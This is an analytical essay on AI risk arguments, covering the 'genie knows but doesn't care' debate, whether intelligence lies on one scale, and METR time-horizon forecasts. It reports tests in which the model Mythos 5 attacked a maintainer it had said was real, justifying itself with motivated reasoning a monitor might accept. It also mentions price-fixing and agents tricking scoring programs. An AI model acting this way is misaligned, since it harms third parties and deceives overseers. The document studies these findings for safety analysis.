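An old objection to the paperclip story is that a machine that understood people well enough to defeat them would surely also understand they never wanted endless paperclips.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, developed this argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title refers to a machine that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a drip of a pleasure-inducing drug. Loosemore points out that the machine would have overwhelming evidence that its programmers meant something else. To go ahead, it would have to treat its own conclusion as infallible and ignore that evidence. He argues that a machine that reasoned this way would make absurd mistakes about everything and never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker similarly finds it incoherent to imagine an AI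 brilliant enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, gave the standard reply in the title of his essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). A superintelligence could understand perfectly what its makers wanted and have no reason to do it. The makers have to set its goals while it is still too simple to grasp their intentions, and once it can grasp them, it will judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. Yudkowsky often compares this to evolution, which shaped people through their success at reproducing, though people use contraception even when they understand this.

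Whether Loosemore's objection applies depends on how the machine gets its goal. Yudkowsky's maximiser has a number to increase, so it has nothing to misunderstand and the objection doesn't apply. But a machine given its goal in ordinary words has to work out what they mean, and one that did this badly would probably be bad at other things too. Today's agents get their tasks in words and usually understand them, so Loosemore and Pinker have a point about these systems. But training a system to interpret requests well doesn't guarantee that it will respect every limit the person had in mind.

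Järviniemi and colleagues tested something close to this. An agent on a long task can't fit its whole history in its context window, so it periodically writes a summary and continues from that. They took Mythos 5's summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated results, or asked it directly about the situation.

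The model usually answered that attacking would be harmful and outside the task once it had about four additions, yet it still attacked in every run with all 16. Most of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the exception, possibly because it more often suspected a test. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

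Bensinger's reply predicts this kind of gap between knowing and doing. Opus 5's price-fixing is a similar case, and Claudius's discounts are a less serious one. But the attacks don't show that the model fully understood the harm and was indifferent to it. In many runs, it never mentioned possible harm. In others, it concluded that the maintainer was simulated, often for bad reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue.

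They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks. They can't confirm this because they lack details of the training and rely partly on the model's own written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so its intent is hard to establish.

Mythos 5 misjudged a basic fact about the maintainer, and it gave invalid reasons more often than less capable Claude models did. Greater capability didn't bring a more accurate view of the maintainer in this case. An optimiser that came to believe whatever suited its plan would predict people worse, which would help those trying to stop it. But it could also be harder to catch, since a monitor that reads its reasoning might accept the excuse.

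Instructions affected Mythos 5's behaviour more than information did. When the researchers added an explicit order not to attack to the 16 pieces of evidence, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. A paperclip maximiser would obey such an order only if obeying led to more paperclips, so Mythos 5 wasn't behaving like a simple maximiser of its task. But an order that the model disobeys about one time in eight isn't a dependable safeguard, and it protects people only from actions that someone thought to forbid.

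### How today's models differ from the maximiser

In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that current models resemble the classic maximiser much less than early writers on AI risk expected. They point out that language models learn by imitating human text, so the models' goals tend to be roughly human. They find it hard to imagine such a model recounting a pile of paperclips for ever. On this view, the orthogonality thesis could be true of possible minds in general and still be a poor guide to the ones people are building.

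In several cases, agents have put other concerns ahead of their assigned goals. Claudius gave its profits away to please customers, and Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service while it was supposed to be making money. In AISI's simulations, Opus 5 and most of the newer models that held back from attacking mainly gave the reason that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, which suggests that they might attack more often if it were easier.

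A model that imitates people can still be unsafe to deal with. People lie about rival quotes, fix prices and create fake accounts, and human writing describes all of this. A model trained on that writing has these tricks available from the start, which the thought experiment doesn't assume.

Salib and Goldstein also expect AI models to become less like people. Reasoning models go through a further stage of training that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check, much as AlphaZero's training rewarded winning. They think this could push models back towards the strange, single-minded behaviour described in the classic arguments. The findings on Mythos 5 are compatible with that, though AISI's suggestion that training explains them is still a hypothesis. Later Claude models made fewer attacks, which might mean that developers can correct the tendency, or just that those models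 recognise when they are being tested.

Even an AI with humanlike goals could come into conflict with people over scarce resources, as people do with one another. Salib and Goldstein argue that whether the two sides fought or cooperated would depend on what each expected the other to do. They propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides would have something to gain from keeping agreements. A paperclip maximiser might keep its agreements too, as long as it expected that to produce more paperclips than breaking them.

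## Whether intelligence can be placed on a single line

Claude Mythos 5 could write malicious code for a real software project, but it reasoned badly about whether the project's maintainer was a real person. Such a system is hard to place on a single line from less to more intelligent, yet many discussions of superintelligence rely on one. On this view, a machine masters human psychology, like other subjects, as it moves up the line, so a machine far enough above us would understand us better than we understand each other.

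### From the mouse to Einstein

Haas (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, quotes a talk in which Bostrom said that most people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Albert Einstein or the physicist Ed Witten far away at the other. Bostrom expects AI to follow a different scale. He expects it to reach the level of a mouse after many years of work, that of a chimpanzee after many more, and eventually that of the village idiot, then to pass Witten a few moments later. "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," he said. In *Superintelligence*, as quoted by organism.earth, he wrote that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds" on a less human-centred view.

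Yudkowsky uses a similar diagram in *My Childhood Role Model*. He puts the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot belong close together because they have the same brain parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was the genius. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

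Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may have had different distances in mind. Yudkowsky measures distance "in the space of brain designs", which is roughly how much one brain would have to change to become another. Hofstadter may have been thinking of what the people being compared could do. A small change in design can make a large difference to performance, just as disconnecting one wire can stop a car. So even if Einstein's brain is nearly the same as anyone else's, AI might still take a long time to get from ordinary performance to Einstein's.

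### How long machines took to cross the human range

Scott Alexander compared the picture with the record in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, which he published in 2017. He had once found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, partly because of Go. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later, a program beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. But Katja Grace of AI Impacts had collected longer records, in which programs had usually improved gradually from the level of poor human players to that of the best. AI Impacts published these figures in 2020:

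| Task | Part of the human range | Time AI took to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Sorting photographs by subject | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

Sorting photographs comes closest to Bostrom's picture. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that computers took more than 14 years to match an untrained person, then only three to match a trained one. In Go, by contrast, programs reached beginner level within 19 years of the first attempt but needed over 30 more to surpass every human player, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

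These records are for programs built for one task. A general model could cross the human range in many tasks at once, and perhaps faster. In forecasting, for example, the professionals' large lead over the bots almost disappeared within a year. But in the older records, programs did not always cross the human range quickly.

Grace suggested that people vary because they carry different harmful mutations. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but this doesn't tell us how hard it would be to make a better one. Alexander also considered the possibility that human brains aren't built for chess. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it only runs the game Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of the game's blocks, and it is extremely slow however good the computer is. A bad chess player's brain may likewise be powerful but have to play chess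 in a very inefficient way. But people's brains should be well suited to driving, and it seemed to Alexander that self-driving cars had also stalled between the worst and the best human drivers.

He also considered that a machine might be better than people at some parts of a task and worse at others. Self-driving cars in 2017 reacted faster than people but coped worse with ice or animals on the road, so their overall performance was within the human range. He accepted that this happens, but found it surprising that the average fell within that range so often.

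His last suggestion was that Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong and the human range is huge. Perhaps a mouse should score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Animal brains don't settle the question, because the relative size of the gaps depends on how we compare the scores. On one measure of brain size relative to body size, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. By ratio, the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger, since the chimpanzee scores five times as high as the mouse and the human only three times as high as the chimpanzee. By subtraction, the step from chimpanzee to human is larger, at 5 points compared with 2. Both methods put the animals in the same order, but Bostrom's claim that AI will rush past us depends on the distances between them.

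### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also object to ranking intelligence on a single line. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. A mind can be good at achieving some goals and bad at achieving others, and nobody has a definitive list of goals or a correct way to weigh them.

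Suppose a person scores 50 in a mathematics test and 80 in a test of social understanding, and a machine scores 95 and 40. If mathematics gets a weight w and social understanding gets the rest, the machine has the higher total when

95w + 40(1 − w) > 50w + 80(1 − w)

This is true when w is more than about 0.47. Someone who gives mathematics half the weight will call the machine more intelligent, and someone who gives it 40% will call the person more intelligent. The scores don't determine which weight is right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that any formula that yields a precise total will have an equally plausible alternative that yields a very different total.

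They also object to using "human level" as a reference point. The standard shifts, since people stopped treating chess as a peak of intellect once machines had mastered it. It is also centred on humans, who learn language easily but have a small working memory, are slow at arithmetic, and would do badly on a test designed around dolphins' abilities. IQ tests don't solve the problem, because solving puzzles may not go together with broader abilities in a machine, even if it does in people.

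Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to ranking minds on a single line, and their objection does not depend on how fast AI improves. Someone who predicts exponential rather than linear growth can still hold the single-scale view. In fact, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, a graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs a single quantity called intelligence on its vertical axis.

Placing intelligence on a line also requires a unit. If four successive systems score 1, 2, 4 and 8, their scores grow exponentially. The base-2 logarithms of those scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which grow linearly, although the ranking is the same. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a related point about real tests. Getting six questions out of ten right doesn't make someone 50% better at mathematics than a person who gets four.

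Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds that work like ours familiar intelligence, and expect AI to be strange intelligence, which would combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within the same subject, and make mistakes that few people would make. Image-recognition programs already behave like this. Researchers can make a program misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Other researchers found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which counts against critics who take the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

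Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI systems with such uneven abilities "savant systems". Schneider warns that people who expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. AI might never pass through the stage of human-level intelligence that Bostrom calls Humanville.

### Whether abilities improve together

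The technology writer Kevin Kelly made an earlier version of the critique in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly also thinks that minds, like other engineered things, face trade-offs. A mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist, so he expects many new kinds of mind, but none that does everything better than people do.

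Test results for AI models are evidence against a strict trade-off between abilities. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 standard tests, called benchmarks, rank the models. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, or 0.68 when the two covered different subjects. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

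These correlations partly result from how researchers choose models and tests. Epoch AI notes that including models released years apart raises the correlations, because the later ones are better at almost everything. The 2026 paper acknowledges that if one factor explains 75% of the variation, the ten benchmarks may largely measure the same thing.

The correlations also have two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the contingent case, developers have to work on each ability separately, and the scores rise together because customers want all of the abilities. The article finds slight evidence for the contingent case in a second, much smaller pattern, which it calls "Claudiness". Several Claude models were good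 at working as agents but less good at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on agent work.

If the deep explanation is right, a machine trained only to prove theorems would also get better at understanding people, whereas if the contingent one is right, it would need separate training for that. The finding that training models to reason made them slightly worse at imitating people fits the contingent explanation better, though imitating people and predicting them are different skills.

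Even a perfect correlation among models wouldn't show how they compare with people. Suppose the machine in the example above, which scored 95 in mathematics and 40 in social understanding, succeeded an older model that scored 60 and 30. The newer model is better at both, but the person, who scored 50 and 80, is still far ahead of it in social understanding.

### Tasks with answers that can be checked

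Much of the unevenness in today's AI may come from some tasks being easier to check than others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities in general to keep improving quickly. But when they had leading AI agents carry out and write up open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. The researchers describe these as first results and plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

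Training that rewards checkable answers suits mathematical proofs, but nobody can check in the same way whether a model has understood why a colleague has gone quiet. This is a reason to expect models to improve faster at mathematics than at understanding people.

Some social skills have easily counted results, though, such as signatures, donations and changes in opinion ratings. Hackenburg's team trained a model on thousands of conversations to pick persuasive replies, and this increased persuasion. A developer could therefore make a system much better at influencing people without making it any better at explaining them. Forecasts can be checked too, so a manipulator would need to do both checkable and open-ended tasks.

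### Intelligence and power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the single scale, but they think the argument over it misses the source of the danger, which is power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

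They break the fear of AI into two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and growing power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they want to stop the process at the first step, for example by giving a system access only to what it needs for its job. They think people who worry about superintelligence are too pessimistic about this step and concentrate instead on giving powerful systems the right goals.

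Kelly also separates intelligence from achievement. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind could discover how cells age just by thinking about the existing literature, because nobody has done the necessary experiments and they would take time.

Asking what a system controls is a better way to frame the danger than placing it on a line from mouse to Einstein, because it doesn't require ranking the system's mind. If modern people are vastly more powerful than ancestors with much the same brains, a large gap in power can open without a large gap in intelligence. An AI that controlled enough laboratories, bank accounts and computers could therefore be dangerous while still being worse than us at many things.

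### Supersized machines

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on 1 April, parodies arguments that superhuman AI is impossible by offering mock proofs that no machine can be larger than a person. One is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or something more complicated. Another is that humans are universally large, since they can always stand on one another's shoulders. A third is that a machine can never be larger than the same machine together with a human, which closely resembles an argument Narayanan and Kapoor later made about people with AI tools.

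The joke works because lorries are obviously larger than people. A machine can exceed us in a quality even if the concept is vague and has many dimensions. Anyone who concludes from the vagueness of "intelligence" that superhuman AI is impossible has made the mistake the parody describes.

But a lorry is taller, longer, heavier and wider than a person, so any sensible way of combining these measurements makes the lorry bigger. Likewise, a machine that scored 95 in mathematics and 85 in social understanding would beat the person in the example at any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will be ahead of us on virtually every dimension, and the parody can't show that it will.

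In AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, Daniel Reeves uses the parody to argue that the whole objection is a quibble. He first defines human-level AI as AI for which nobody can find any remaining way it is worse than a person. He then notes that adult humans may not be better than chimpanzees in every way either, and decides that his argument doesn't need superiority in every way. People can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because people let them, so whatever chimpanzees do better no longer matters.

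Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their book. They answer no, and accept that gains in intelligence may not always turn into gains in power. But they argue that these complications give no reason to expect AI to stop near the human range. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees.

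The argument is stronger if it doesn't rely on a single line of intelligence and requires only that an AI be ahead in the abilities that decide a conflict. We know which abilities those were in the case of chimpanzees because we can look back. For AI, we would have to say in advance whether understanding people is one of them, and that depends on the route the AI takes.

### Mathematical skill and social skill

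If abilities are uneven, an AI that surpasses every mathematician may still be a poor judge of people. Models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so its success in mathematics would be some evidence of social skill, but only weak evidence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against generalising from a single ability to a system's overall capacities. Testers have to measure directly how well a system predicts people. In experiments that do this, language models are much better at predicting average behaviour than at telling individuals apart.

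The same reasoning applies to reassuring results. A system that misreads individuals could still be dangerous through hacking, weapons design or even fact-heavy persuasion. Failure on a social task, such as misreading a photograph, is evidence of a specific weakness but doesn't show how capable the system is at other tasks.

A capable system may also find ways around its blind spots. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who debated the question with Reeves, compares this to people turning on the light when they enter a dark room. An AI that was bad at reading faces could insist on written contracts. Easwaran still expects any system that attempts something very big to run into tasks it does terribly. He thinks the risk of extinction remains, but that a real catastrophe would look stranger than the usual stories, in which the AI smoothly solves every problem.

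## What capability measurements show about the shape of progress

Researchers can measure progress in AI without ranking whole minds. They test successive models on one kind of task and plot the results by date. The most influential such plot comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's measure has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and recently faster than its long-run trend. Forecasters often extend the plot to predict far more capable systems. Sceptics call this linear extrapolation, despite the exponential growth.

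### Straight lines, exponentials and S-curves

Suppose the longest task an AI can usually finish grows from half an hour to one hour in seven months. A linear forecast adds another half hour every seven months, which gives 2.5 hours after 21 more months. An exponential forecast doubles the length every seven months, which gives 8 hours over the same period.

People who object to "linear extrapolation" of AI progress often have an exponential forecast in mind, which looks like a straight line because forecasters usually draw it on a logarithmic axis. A linear forecast would predict much slower progress than the forecasts they reject.

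But exponential growth can't go on for ever. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, gives the example of bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the edge of the dish. Growth that meets a limit often follows an S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The post lists five possible limits for AI, including computing power and training data, and argues that one is enough to stop exponential growth. A reader agreed that growth would level off, but expected this to happen far above human ability.

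Early data can't settle where the ceiling is. If E is the value on an exponential curve and K is the ceiling, a simple S-curve has the value

S = E × K / (K + E)

When E is small compared with K, the two curves are almost the same. The table starts at half an hour, with a doubling time of seven months.

| Months | Exponential (hours) | S-curve with a ceiling of 32 hours | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours |
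|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 8 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| 42 | 32 | 16 | 31 |
| 56 | 128 | 26 | 113 |

For the first 14 months, the three curves differ by about 6% at most. Measurements of AI are much less precise than that. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5 is 214 minutes, with a confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes.

### How METR measures a time horizon

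Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring an AI by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. It pays professionals to do them as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

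p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the task's length, p is the agent's chance of completing it, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is one half. This curve is also a sigmoid, but it describes one agent's success on tasks of different lengths, so it is not evidence about whether progress over time will level off.

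GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the discussion site LessWrong. On the same curve, its chance of completing an eight-hour task is about one in four.

A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. Their chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

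In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had a horizon of about an hour. They predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

METR recalculated the trend in January 2026 using 228 tasks instead of 170. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the same doubling time as before for the whole period, 196 days, but shorter doubling times for recent models, of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

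The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year.

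### The plateau predicted in February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 models that led the field at release, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. An S-curve is steepest at its inflection point and flattens afterwards. Theirs reached that point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

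METR had also considered S-curves but rejected them because it saw no sign of growth slowing. It also warns that when the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this one's ceiling is twice its value there. METR had measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released two months before the inflection date, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released a month after it. The ceiling must therefore be around 200 minutes.

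METR had already measured a longer horizon when the paper appeared. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in December and revised this to 320 minutes in January, though the lower end of the margin of error was still 170 minutes. Two weeks after the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a lower bound of 5.3 hours, which was still above the ceiling.

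The next table starts from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and shows what different rules would have predicted for ten months later, about when GPT-6 Astra appeared.

| Rule | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|
| S-curve with its inflection in June 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Linear, adding as many minutes a month as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 10 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) | 16 hours |
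| Doubling every 131 days (trend since 2023) | 27 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days (trend since 2024) | 57 hours |
| Measured for GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours |

The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by November. But the S-curve's prediction was too low by a factor of more than ten, and the linear prediction was too low by a factor of four.

Ge and colleagues also built a second model, in which a system's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the training that teaches it to reason step by step. They estimated that the first curve had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026. This model matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's long-run trend implied a horizon of about ten hours in mid-2026. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection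 point, so the second model allowed for perhaps 20 hours, which is also too low.

The first curve had fitted the past very well, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so a 10% error mattered far more for a model with a two-hour horizon than for one with a two-minute horizon, and the few most recent models largely determined the curve's shape. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

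Their theory could still be right even though the curve failed. They prove that a product of several S-curves can keep growing quickly as long as new ones keep starting, and that it levels off after the last one. On this view, exponential progress in AI depends on a series of breakthroughs. That may well be true, but no one can use the theory to predict a plateau without knowing when the breakthroughs will stop.

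### Whether progress sped up in 2026

A doubling time that falls from seven months to under four suggests acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested for this using Anthropic's internal data. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark results, including some for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

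The published part of the evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
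| Estimate when other developers' models are included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

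Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in speed, but he thinks the internal models' scores rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits quite well.

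"Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points a year. The figure is therefore open to the objection in Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that equal steps in a score may not be equal amounts of progress.

Time horizons may have this problem too, even though minutes are a familiar unit, because equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Above that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024. If their horizons have kept doubling since then, their underlying ability must have improved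 faster than the horizons alone suggest.

### How well the tasks represent real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR warns that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. The people METR times are also new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need less time.

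The November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results agree with what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan found when AI agents attempted open-ended research.

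In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He estimates that the trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. When he compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

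Critics have questioned Naam's decision to derive the METR side of the comparison from the Epoch index instead of from direct tests. They have also suggested that some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the observed horizons too short. But even if he overstates the gap tenfold, a system with a horizon of a day on tidy tasks could be unreliable after a few hours of ordinary work. A paperclip maximiser's plans would be more like ordinary work, since nobody would give it complete instructions for taking over a company or a program to check each step.

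### Few long tasks and many choices

The estimates are least reliable for the best models. In January, METR's test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. The latest models could already do most of the tasks in the test, so it could no longer be used to distinguish a very good model from an even better one. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* also reports that reviewers judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, which can happen when an agent tricks the scoring program instead of doing the task.

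The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR updated its task set in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. The update shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Estimates of how fast the horizon grows are more robust than estimates of its length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), another LessWrong analysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects every model equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if, for example, METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks,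 and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how AI could automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. The project has called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The scenario used a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before, rather than simply extending METR's line.

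A small change to such a curve can move its predictions by years. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, then infinitely many doublings take

D + rD + r²D + … = D / (1 − r)

Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 5% less, that happens after 80 months, and if the doubling time stays constant, it never happens. A few years of noisy data can't reliably distinguish a 5% speed-up from a 10% one, so the forecast depends heavily on the forecaster's prior beliefs. When METR compared curves in March 2025, an ordinary exponential fitted its data much better than a curve that accelerates in this way.

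Readers began checking the scenario within months. In August 2025, commenters in tdo's thread pointed out that its curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was only 25 minutes. At the end of the year, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, so if the ratio was similar for Opus 4.5, the curve was much too high. Scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, were also lower than predicted, at 75% in a month they were supposed to end at 85%.

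By November 2026 the two sides disagreed about whether AI progress was behind or ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overstated the length of tasks AI can do in real work at OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100. Mowshowitz says that the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic puts reality several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, because Naam measures how reliably models do ordinary tasks, while Mowshowitz measures how quickly their benchmark scores rise.

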